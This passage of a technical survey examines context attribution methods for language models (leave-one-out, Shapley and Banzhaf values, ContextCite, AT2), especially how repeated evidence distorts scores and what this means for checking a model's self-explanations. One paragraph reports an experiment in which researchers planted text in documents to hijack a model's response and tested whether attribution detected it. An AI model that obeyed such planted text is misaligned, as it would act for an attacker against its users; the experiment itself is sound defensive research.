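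*CUE-R* (2026) reports a similar effect in real systems, where removing two supporting passages together did far more damage than removing either one alone. In practice, copies of the same evidence rarely score exactly 0, because removing one may still slightly lower the model's confidence. But their scores can be too small to distinguish from those of irrelevant passages.

A low score can also mean that the model could produce the answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out can show if a model took a claim from a passage or from memory. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to redundant evidence, which lets a model produce the same value from its remaining sources or from memory, so removing a source causes only a small drop wherever the claim came from.

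Some methods resolve this ambiguity wrongly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes everything to the model's own knowledge if no segment has a positive leave-one-out score. If the context contained only the three news items, the rule would conclude that the model already knew about the closure, even though removing all three lowers the payoff by 24. One extra run with an empty context would reveal the mistake, because the payoff would stay the same if the model had answered from memory.

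The extra run is less informative when the context also contains segments that need each other. In the full bridge example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 27 and the context is worth 41, a gap of 14. The copies' scores are too low by 24 in total, but the two river segments each get the full 10 that they produce together, so that 10 is counted twice and the gap shrinks from 24 to 14.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, give some idea of how much this matters. Using language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, they trained a simple predictor to estimate leave-one-out scores from the model's attention, which is how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Across 3,279 questions, they checked how often the top-scoring unit was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. On questions where deleting a single marked unit lowered the answer's probability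 by at least five percentage points, the predictor beat actual leave-one-out by 1.2 points on one model and 4.6 on another. On the other questions, which include those with redundant evidence, it was ahead by 20 to 30 points on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second.

These gaps probably exaggerate the failures of leave-one-out. Human annotators mark what supports the answer, which may not be what the model used. The model could also answer some of the questions without the document, so a low score for the marked passage is correct in those cases.

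### How often documents repeat a fact

Copies are too common for an experimenter to dismiss. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables. One example is a question about the largest percentage of voters who ever thought that a campaign involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The answer, 92 per cent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The collection lists only the chart on page 7 as evidence.

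A passage elsewhere in the document counted as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing. In the first collection, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5 per cent of 154 test questions had a strict copy outside the listed evidence. In the second, MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images, and for 28 per cent of 196 questions an unlisted candidate supplied a needed fact by itself. The rate depends heavily on the kind of document. It was 14 out of 26 for questions about financial reports, which state the same figure in several places, and 1 out of 24 for questions about tutorial slides.

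Claude, an AI model, made the annotations, and two people independently checked 60 of the questions. They largely confirmed the copies that Claude had found, but they also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions from each collection where Claude had found none. Correcting for this would raise the rates to about a third, though the correction is rough because it is based on so few questions. An earlier sample from MMLongBench-Doc, which Yuan and colleagues used to settle their procedure, had a rate of 43 per cent.

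### Masking one copy and masking them all

To see how copies affect a removal test, the experimenters gave four models six pages of a document at a time. The pages always included the listed evidence, any page with a copy, and some distractors. The experiment covered 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts that seemed to appear only once. Three models read images of the pages, with grey boxes over the masked lines. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text, with a placeholder for each masked line.

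The experimenters kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with nothing masked. They then masked the listed evidence alone, and separately masked every known instance of the fact. If an answer stays correct under the first mask but not the second, it depends on the fact, but a test that removes only one region would miss this dependence.

| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Still correct, listed evidence masked | Still correct, all instances masked | Dependence missed by the single mask | Validity check (limit 20%) |
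|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 14.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11.6% |

The single mask failed to detect dependence on the fact in 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers, so damage to the page does not explain the result.

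The last column reports a check that Yuan and colleagues fixed before running any model. If a control fact appears only once, masking it should stop the model from answering correctly. They required that at most 20 per cent of the control answers remain correct after masking. The check excluded questions that the model could answer without the document. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed, so by the paper's rule the masking is not validated for those two models.

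Most of these failures occurred because the experimenters' text search had missed a copy of the fact elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture. This explains 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving controls and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19. Excluding those cases lowers the rates to 6.5 and 9.4 per cent, but this correction is post hoc. Overlooked copies also make the answer survive both masks, so they would lower the share in the fifth column, not inflate it. The results for Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-4B are the most reliable and also the highest.

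The samples are small, and each percentage in the fifth column has a margin of error of about 20 points. The facts were also a selected set in which a copy was always present. In the subset from the random test sample, the missed share was again 40 to 55 per cent, but this comes from 10 to 14 answers per model, and only Qwen3-4B passed the validity check on that subset. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is large when a copy is present, but much weaker evidence of how often the effect would occur in ordinary use.

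Copies also affect methods that remove many segments at once. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite, developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, on Qwen3-4B. ContextCite removes random halves of the context and fits a linear model to the results to score each block of text. When the fact appeared once, the block with the listed evidence scored 32.8 and ranked 2.7 on average. When the fact had copies, that block scored 10.1 and its average rank fell to 13. All the instances together scored 30.6, so ContextCite had divided roughly the same credit among them. This is better than giving every copy 0, but a user who reads only the top few blocks could still miss the fact. The rankings were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.46 between the scores from 64 and 128 random contexts.

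Benchmarks may hide the problem. DocAttriBench, which tests whether models can point to their evidence, defines the correct region by masking each element of a page in turn and choosing the one whose removal hurts the answer most. It then discards ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it retained 78 of the 115 without copies of the evidence but only 11 of the 30 with them. They did not have the benchmark's filtering records, so they report this only as an association. If the filter is responsible, the benchmark underrepresents the questions on which single removals fail.

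### Three questions about a repeated fact

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a removal test can seem to answer together:

- Is this region necessary? An experimenter removes the region and checks whether the answer changes.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? An experimenter removes every instance of the fact and checks whether the answer changes.
- Which instance did the model read?

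Leave-one-out correctly shows that S2 is unnecessary while S3 and S4 are present. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the answer does not depend on the council's order, or that a model which cites S2 must be wrong. A test that rejects a citation whenever removing the cited passage leaves the answer unchanged makes this mistake with every copied fact.

Philosophers call the underlying problem overdetermination. Suppose that two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if either match alone had been missing, so by that test neither match is a cause. David Lewis based the theory of causation in *Causation* (1973) on this kind of test, but he set aside symmetrical cases like the arsonists because he had no firm intuitions about them. Joseph Halpern, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition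 of Causality* (2015), counts the two matches together as the cause, and each match as part of it. Removing every instance of a fact together applies the same idea to text.

Removals cannot establish which instance the model read. Two models could both have the 128 payoffs of the bridge example, even though one takes the council's order from S2, turning to S3 or S4 only if S2 is missing, and the other draws on all three equally. Because their payoffs are identical, leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf each give both models the same scores. Yet the self-explanation "I relied on S2" is accurate for the first model and incomplete for the second. Similarly, if the first match burns the forest before the second one lands, only the first caused the fire, although the forest would still have burned without it.

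An experimenter who wants to know which copy the model read therefore needs evidence from inside the model. A test that relies on removals alone can fairly require a self-explanation only to name the right fact and at least one place where it appears.

### Removing the copies together

Treating the copies as one segment fixes this problem with leave-one-out. In the bridge example, removing S2, S3 and S4 together lowers the payoff from 41 to 17, so the council's order scores 24. The river segments still score 10 each, the wind forecast 7 and the paintwork 0. The council's order moves from last place to first, which seems right because it contributes most to the answer.

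These scores add up to 51, more than the 41 that the context is worth, because each river segment still gets full credit for their joint effect. If the experimenter also groups S5 and S6, the pair scores 10 and the total is 7 + 24 + 10 + 0 = 41. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf now give the same scores because the four groups do not interact, but the experimenter could form these groups only by already knowing which segments interact.

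Grouping errors can undo the repair. If the experimenter groups S2 and S3 but overlooks S4, both the group and S4 score 0. If the experimenter adds the history of the paintwork to the three news items, the group still scores 24, but an irrelevant segment shares the credit.

Finding copies by removal alone takes a lot of computation. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that testing alternative sources requires joint interventions, but an experimenter has to know which segments to remove together. Removing any two of the three news items changes nothing, so only a search through sets of three would find them. There are 35 such sets with seven segments and 7,140 with 36, the median number of units in the documents that Cheng and colleagues used. Leave-one-out is attractive because it takes little computation,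 and a search like this loses that advantage.

Comparing the texts takes less computation. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple procedure that merges near-duplicate sentences into clusters and cites every member of each cluster. This should work well for news items that repeat an agency report almost word for word, but it would miss a sentence that restates a chart. In 16 of the 30 MMLongBench-Doc test questions with copies, at least one copy was in a different medium from the listed evidence.

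Yuan and colleagues built a detector that finds repeated evidence by comparing meanings. A model that reads images first writes down the fact that the listed region provides, along with its key numbers and names. A search then collects other regions that might contain the fact, and the model checks whether each one is enough to establish it on its own. They mask the original region and all the regions that pass.

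The detector found about half of the pages with copies, well short of the 70 per cent goal. Even so, masking what it found lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86 per cent to 32–38 per cent on the three models in the main comparison. Masking every instance known to the annotators lowered it to 20–24 per cent, so the detector achieved 78 or 79 per cent of that reduction on each model. It did better here than its overall detection rate suggests because it only had to find copies on the six pages in view. Masking the same amount of unrelated text made little difference.

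A cruder rule, masking every block that contains one of the key numbers or names, lowered survival further, to 8–21 per cent. But it covered three times as much of the page, and only 27 per cent of the extra blocks it masked were copies, compared with 61 per cent for the detector. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5 per cent of the control questions, compared with 3.3 per cent. A figure such as "41%" can occur many times in a report with different meanings, so removing every occurrence tests more than one fact.

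Even a perfect detector would need a definition of a copy. Yuan and colleagues distinguish strict copies from loose ones, such as "about a third" where the listed evidence gives 33 per cent. Counting loose copies raises the rate in MMDocRAG from 28 to 42 per cent. A loose copy is enough to support the answer "roughly a third" but perhaps not "33 per cent", so the right grouping depends on the answer as well as the documents.

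## Shapley values and the demand that scores add up

Grouping the copies fixes leave-one-out, but an experimenter has to find them first. Shapley values give copies credit without that step. In the bridge example, each of the three news items about the council's order scores 8. These scores add up to 24, which is how much the payoff falls when an experimenter removes all three items.

The same holds whenever groups of segments don't interact with one another. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shapley Context Pruning* that a segment's Shapley value in the whole context then equals its Shapley value within its own group. By efficiency, the scores in each group add up to what the group is worth, and the experimenter doesn't need to know where the groups begin and end.

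Dividing by the total of 41 turns these scores into percentages. The council's order accounts for 59 per cent of the context's effect, the river segments for 24 per cent and the forecast for 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues read efficiency as a guarantee that no part of the context's value goes unexplained or gets counted twice. Leave-one-out leaves value unexplained for the news items and counts value twice for the river segments.

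The percentages are shares of the context's effect, not of the answer. The model already gave "yes" a probability of 10 per cent with no context, and no segment gets credit for that. Negative scores also make percentages awkward. If documents 1, 2 and 3 score 20, 30 and −10, the total is 40, so document 2 accounts for 75 per cent and document 3 for −25 per cent. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) leave out negative scores when they calculate shares, which would reduce document 2's share to 60 per cent.

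### What "60% came from document 2" claims

"I used document 2" means that document 2 made a difference. This could be true whether its share was 5 per cent or 95 per cent, so it doesn't depend on what the scores add up to. "I relied on document 2 more than on document 3" ranks the two documents but doesn't depend on a total either. "60% came from document 2" does, because it gives document 2 a share of the whole and leaves 40 per cent for everything else.

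Even a claim about shares doesn't by itself require efficiency, because anyone can make a set of scores add up to 100 per cent by dividing each score by their sum. Rescaled this way, leave-one-out would give each river segment 37 per cent, the wind forecast 26 per cent and the council's order nothing. Efficiency is a stronger requirement because the scores must add up to a measured total before any rescaling. Randl and colleagues prefer methods that meet it because the scores are comparable in scale and a gap between their sum and the measured total reveals an error.

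The case for efficiency is strongest when there is something to divide. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want search engines to pay the publishers whose pages contribute to AI-written answers. A fixed budget has to be spent in full, so the shares must add up to 100 per cent. A user who asks a model what it relied on is not dividing a budget. If the model answers with percentages, an experimenter can fairly require them to add up, but not if it only lists documents, because a list implies no total.

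Percentages for single segments are also hard to test. River segment S5 contributes either 0 or 10 to any context, never its Shapley value of 5, so "12% came from S5" doesn't predict the result of any single removal. The equal split between S5 and S6 comes from efficiency and symmetry together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that Shapley's four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. The claim that 24% came from the two river segments together is easier to defend, because removing both lowers the payoff by 10 out of 41.

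A segment's share also depends on how many copies it has. A fourth report of the council's order would lower S2's score from 8 to 6, even if the model processed S2 as before. If each news item came from a different publisher, a publisher could raise its total from 8 to 12 by posting its item twice. This is a serious problem for payments. For self-explanations, it means that adding a document with no new information can make a percentage wrong.

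### The number of model calls

An exact Shapley value requires the payoff of all 2<sup>n</sup> contexts that n segments can form. Permutation sampling takes fewer model calls when the context is long. The experimenter adds the segments to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and records each change in the payoff. Averaging each segment's changes over M random orders estimates its Shapley value. This takes about M × n model calls.

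Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses regression instead. It takes a sample of contexts and fits a linear function to their payoffs, with one coefficient per segment. A context with s segments gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of contexts of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full contexts, so the fitted function has to match both exactly, and the coefficients add up to the total. If the sample includes every context, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. Randl and colleagues set the number of calls at 10n, or 2<sup>n</sup> if that is smaller.

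| Method | 6 segments | 10 segments | 50 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| Exact Shapley values | 64 | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Permutation sampling, 50 orders | 300 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Kernel SHAP, 10n calls | 60 | 100 | 500 |

Exact Shapley values for 50 segments would take about 36 million years at one model call per second. With six segments, exact values take only 64 calls, so there is no reason to estimate them because Kernel SHAP saves only four calls. Permutation sampling would revisit the same 64 contexts many times, though storing the results caps the total at 64 calls.

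Chen and colleagues use 50 orders by default, though they recommend more, and they prove a bound on the error. If the payoffs lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

B · √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M)

of the true Shapley value, apart from any error in the payoffs themselves. For ten segments, 50 orders and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.49B, or almost half the range of the payoffs. Reducing it to 0.1B would take about 1,200 orders and 12,000 calls, when exact values need only 1,024. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller.

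They can still change a ranking. In the bridge example, S2 contributes 24 in a third of the orders and nothing in the rest. With 50 random orders, its estimated score has a standard error of 1.6 and falls below the wind forecast's score of 7 about a quarter of the time. The three copies can't all fall below 7, because one of them comes first in every order, so their estimates always add up to 24.

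For the same reason, a correct total doesn't show that the split is accurate. The changes along any one order add up to the right total, so permutation sampling gives that total even with M = 1. Kernel SHAP constrains its fit to give the right total. The error check that Randl and colleagues describe is useful for other methods, but it can't detect sampling error in these two.

Some shortcuts need no extra calls. Randl and colleagues sample contexts in complementary pairs, where every document missing from one is present in the other. They run Kernel SHAP repeatedly on parts of the sample and average the results, which brings the estimates closer to the exact values. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, score whole documents first, then the sentences in high-scoring documents, then the words. Together with faster ways of running the model, this cut the time for word-level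 scores from hours to minutes, and document-level scores took seconds. Starting with documents is safer with Shapley values than with leave-one-out, which could discard every document that repeats a fact before scoring any sentences.

### Shapley values as a reference for retrieved documents

Systems that answer from retrieved documents often use only a handful, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the texts behind an answer, presents Shapley values as a way around the limitations of leave-one-out. Randl and colleagues use exact values as the target for their estimates. They found that three open models used documents in a nearly all-or-nothing way, with relevant documents scoring consistently high and irrelevant ones close to zero. If that is typical, a list of the documents used would convey most of the information in a percentage split.

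Patel and colleagues also treat exact Shapley values as a reference. They took 100 questions each from the datasets HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, with six sources per question. Two people labelled the relevant sources. To compute exact values, the researchers had a model answer each question from every subset of the six sources. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 1, and was shown the true answer when the dataset included one.

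Their own method, MaxShapley, avoids these repeated runs. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. For one key point, the payoff of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set. The payoff for the whole answer is a weighted sum of the payoffs for the key points, with equal weights in the experiments.

Shapley values are easy to compute when the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in it. Suppose three sources support a key point with ratings of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. All three split the first 0.3 equally, the top two split the next 0.4 equally, and the top source gets the last 0.3. Their scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to the highest rating, 1. This method only requires sorting the ratings, so it needs no sampling.

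Patel and colleagues compared the top-scoring sources with the human labels using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources in both sets by the number in either. On MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and used 5.4 per cent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well. Leave-one-out scored only 0.52 on HotpotQA. MaxShapley's rankings correlated strongly with the exact Shapley rankings on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and moderately on MS MARCO.

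These results mainly concern whether a source supports the answer. MaxShapley never reruns the model with a source removed, so it would credit a document that supports the answer even if the model had ignored it. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, it is a corroborative method. Such a method may be what a payment scheme needs, but it cannot show whether a self-explanation is faithful.

The exact values are an imperfect reference too, because calculating every payoff removes sampling error but not errors in the payoffs themselves. Each payoff is a grader's score for the quality of a newly written answer, not the probability of the original one, and the grader was sensitive to wording. In one case, it gave 0.3 to an answer based on four relevant sources and 1.0 to an equivalent answer written after an irrelevant source was added, so the irrelevant source seemed to contribute 0.7. Repeating the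 grading ten times gave the same two grades, so averaging would not have helped. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did, and Patel and colleagues attribute this to the grader.

### A comparison that changes only the rule

Chen and colleagues compared Shapley values with leave-one-out on the same payoffs. Their system ranks the sentences of a context and deletes the least useful ones before a language model reads the rest. They trained a small neural network, with about 3 million parameters, to estimate the payoff, which is how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question.

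Choosing between Shapley values and leave-one-out made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks. On HotpotQA, a supporting sentence outranked a distractor in 78.35 per cent of pairs with Shapley values and in 77.89 per cent with leave-one-out. On MS MARCO the figures were 77.29 and 77.26 per cent. Shapley values took about twice as long to compute on both. In another test, the experimenters hid five facts in a long text and measured how many were among the top-scoring sentences. Leave-one-out had an average recall of 0.685. The Shapley estimates reached 0.655 with 50 random orders and needed 500 to match leave-one-out, at 0.687.

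The rules gave different scores on an example that Chen and colleagues designed to contain repeated facts. Two sentences reported a new standard dose of a painkiller, and two others named the person who had issued it. Leave-one-out gave these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, no higher than those of unrelated sentences about hallway lights and meeting times. Their Shapley scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. Only one sentence said that the old dose had been withdrawn, and it scored 1.2 under leave-one-out and 1.3 under Shapley.

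Both rules therefore seem adequate for ranking sentences when evidence is rarely repeated, and leave-one-out needs less computation. The comparison may be slightly biased towards Shapley values, since Chen and colleagues trained the network to give supporting sentences higher Shapley scores. The comparison also doesn't show how a language model used its context, because the payoffs are the small network's estimates rather than probabilities of an answer.

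### Contexts the model never saw

A common objection to Shapley values is that they depend heavily on contexts the user never supplied. With seven segments, 43 per cent of the weight in each segment's score goes to contexts that contain at most two of the other six. This weighting can reverse the sign of a score.

In the museum example, the payoff is 5 with only segment B, the Friday rule, and 30 with both B and segment A, the normal closing time. Suppose that A alone lowered the payoff by 35 instead of 5, because a model that reads only A becomes very sure of "18:00". Adding A would then change the payoff by −35 when the context is empty and by 25 when B is present, so A's Shapley value would be −5. B's would be 35, and the total would still be 30. But the model read both segments, and without A the probability of "20:00" would have fallen from about 73 to 18 per cent, so a self-explanation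 that names A seems right even though A's score is negative.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that testing only the full context and single removals gives copies no credit. Removing either S2 or the history of the paintwork from the full context changes the score by 0, and they differ only when the other two copies are missing. Any share of the context's total effect also depends on the empty context, because the total effect is defined relative to it. And a shorter context can still make an ordinary prompt, such as when a search engine finds two documents instead of seven.

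These replies justify using some smaller contexts, but not Shapley's weights, which are largest for the emptiest and fullest contexts. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, so anyone who finds those weights unreasonable has to give up either efficiency or one of the semivalue conditions, such as linearity.

### Guessing at counterfactual questions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores which add up are poorly suited to questions about what would happen if a feature (an input to the model) changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve the chance of approval.

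Their theorem covers every attribution method that is linear and complete, which is their word for efficient. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values have both properties.

Suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the current input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls", and sees only the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

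specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The proof uses the fact that the scores also depend on a baseline, such as the training data, which can lie far from the current input. For any behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by changing the model only outside that neighbourhood.

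The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take many values, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with functions made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Context segments don't meet the first assumption, because a segment can only be present or absent. Asking what happens when it is removed covers both values, so there are no others where the payoff could change. If the context has only one removable segment, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of removing it.

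The theorem doesn't carry over as stated, but a simple example shows that with two or more segments, we still can't determine the effect of removing a single segment from Shapley scores alone. The copies P and Q each have a Shapley value of 10, and so do two segments that are worth 20 together and nothing apart. Removing one segment from the full context leaves the value unchanged in the first case and lowers it by 20 in the second.

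Exact enumeration makes this much less of a problem, because the experimenter has every payoff and can look up the effect of any removal. The problem returns only if the experimenter keeps the scores and discards the payoffs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes Kernel SHAP, did little better than guessing on two such questions. Those tests made small changes to numbers in tables and pixels in images, so they are weak evidence about removing documents.

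### Rankings that survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated with one another in the data. They define the three terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher.
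- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with efficiency, which other researchers also call completeness.

Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender trains it 20 times with different random seeds, income may come out as more important in about half of the runs and the debt ratio in the other half. Caraker and colleagues assume that such reversals exist for any two features in a correlated group, which they call the Rashomon property. Their proof is that a complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to any model whose attributions have the opposite order.

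This doesn't carry over to checking a self-explanation, because the check involves one trained model. The model's account of its answer doesn't have to be true of another model with a different random seed. Two models can rely on different copies of the council's order, and each can report its own reliance correctly. The ways Caraker and colleagues list to avoid their theorem's conclusion include a procedure that always produces the same model, and they accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model. With exact enumeration and a fixed payoff function, the scores are also fixed. A ranking that follows them is faithful, and an experimenter can make it complete by breaking ties arbitrarily.

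The theorem's logic would apply to a single ranking of the segments meant to hold for successive versions of a chatbot. If one version relied more on S2 and the next more on S3, no complete ranking could be faithful to both. But the theorem doesn't establish that such reversals happen with context segments. Its argument for reversals concerns features that are correlated in the training data, and two documents in a prompt can repeat the same fact without any such correlation.

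## Banzhaf values and the regression that estimates them

An experimenter can find Banzhaf values without computing a single marginal contribution, because a linear regression on the payoffs produces them. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if segment i is present and 0 if it is missing, and approximate the payoff by

c + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>.

When the constant c and the coefficients b<sub>i</sub> minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2<sup>n</sup> contexts, each b<sub>i</sub> is the Banzhaf value of segment i. Hammer and Holzman published this result in 1992 in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*.

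The coefficient b<sub>i</sub> equals the Banzhaf value of segment i because the segments are uncorrelated across the full set of contexts. Segment i is present in half of the contexts that contain segment j and in half of those that don't. When the variables in a regression are uncorrelated, each coefficient depends only on its own variable, so b<sub>i</sub> is the average payoff of the contexts with i minus the average payoff of those without it. Each context S without i pairs with one that adds only i, so this difference is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over every such S, which is the Banzhaf value.

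In the museum example, the contexts with segment A have payoffs of −5 and 30, which average 12.5. Those without it have payoffs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so A's coefficient is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10. B's coefficient is 17.5 − (−2.5) = 20, and the constant is −7.5.

| Segments present | Payoff | Fitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| A | −5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| B | 5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
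| A and B | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The errors come from the interaction between A and B.

Hammer and Holzman studied real-valued functions in 1992, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) restates their result for any payoff. Liu and colleagues, who built the estimator Kernel Banzhaf on this kind of regression, therefore seem to be mistaken when they say the 1992 result covers only payoffs of 0 or 1 that never fall when a segment is added.

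The share of the variation in the payoffs that the linear fit explains is the sum of the squared Banzhaf values, divided by 4 and then by the variance of the payoffs. For the bridge example this is 51.75/94, or 55 per cent. The remaining 45 per cent comes from interactions among the copies and between the two river segments.

### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite applies this regression to language models, using a random sample of contexts instead of all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

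1. Split the context into segments, usually sentences, and choose a sentence of the model's response to explain.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping each segment with probability 1/2 and deleting the rest.
3. Compute the probability that the model would write the original sentence given the shortened context.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, whose lack of limits suits a linear fit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically between 32 and 256 times.
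6. Fit a linear function to the results with a method called LASSO, and read each coefficient as the segment's score.

LASSO minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |b<sub>1</sub>| + … + |b<sub>n</sub>|. Without the penalty, the coefficients would approach the Banzhaf values of the log-odds as the number of random contexts grows.

The penalty is needed because the experimenter usually has fewer runs than coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica using 32 runs on a context of 98 sentences. With 98 coefficients to choose, infinitely many linear functions fit the 32 results exactly. The penalty favours functions in which most coefficients are zero, which is a reasonable guess if the answer depends on only a few sentences. If k of the n segments matter, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to k log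 n.

When the sample includes every context, the penalty moves each Banzhaf value towards zero by the same amount, or to zero if it is closer than that. If the amount is 2 in the bridge example, the wind forecast drops from 7 to 5, and each of the three reports of the council's order drops from 6 to 4. The reports together lose 6 points and the forecast loses only 2, so evidence whose credit is spread over several segments loses the most.

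Explaining one sentence at a time can miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test. So removing the passage about his birth from the context may barely affect the second sentence, even though the passage indirectly led to it.

With few segments, an experimenter can skip both the sampling and the penalty. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) divided a prompt into four parts and computed exact Banzhaf values from all 16 combinations. One part was an arbitrary number that might bias the model's estimate. When the number had a larger effect on the estimate, its Banzhaf value was not always larger.

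### The 2024 evaluation and later methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which are small and now old. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about several documents, questions about whole Wikipedia articles, and news summaries. With 32 random contexts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs there as ContextCite.

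The ContextCite paper also compares its method with a version of Kernel SHAP that used the same penalty. ContextCite found more influential segments, especially when there were few runs. This shows that ContextCite makes better use of a small sample, but not that exact Shapley values would have done worse.

In another experiment, the cause was more clearly known because the researchers planted text in documents to hijack the model's response. They then checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. It did for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The rates on Phi-3-mini were 90 per cent for 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent for 22 computer-generated ones. One of the misses looks more like a success, because ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, and the model also refused without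 the planted text.

ContextCite's main drawback was that it needed at least 32 runs for each response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a method that removes most of this computation. A language model has many attention heads, components that each draw on earlier words to a different degree. AT2 scores a segment by a weighted sum of the attention it gets from each head. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from fitting a separate regression for each response with many random contexts.

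AT2 still targets Banzhaf values. Each segment also stays in a training context with probability 1/2, and training adjusts the weights to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining segments and the log-odds. Within any one example, Banzhaf values or any positive multiple of them maximize this correlation.

Other work has extended or replaced ContextCite. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements back through long conversations with AI agents. Applying ContextCite recursively improved every measure on every model tested, though each application took 64 runs, while attention-based methods took one. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) offers an alternative to ContextCite, which needs full access to the model's output probabilities and so can't be used by someone who can only read a chatbot's replies.

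### Two measures of quality, two preferred rules

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by two measures. The top-k drop is how much the log-probability of the response fell after they removed the k highest-scoring segments. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they removed random segments to create different contexts. They added up the scores of the segments that remained in each context, then checked how well these sums ranked the contexts by the probability of the original response.

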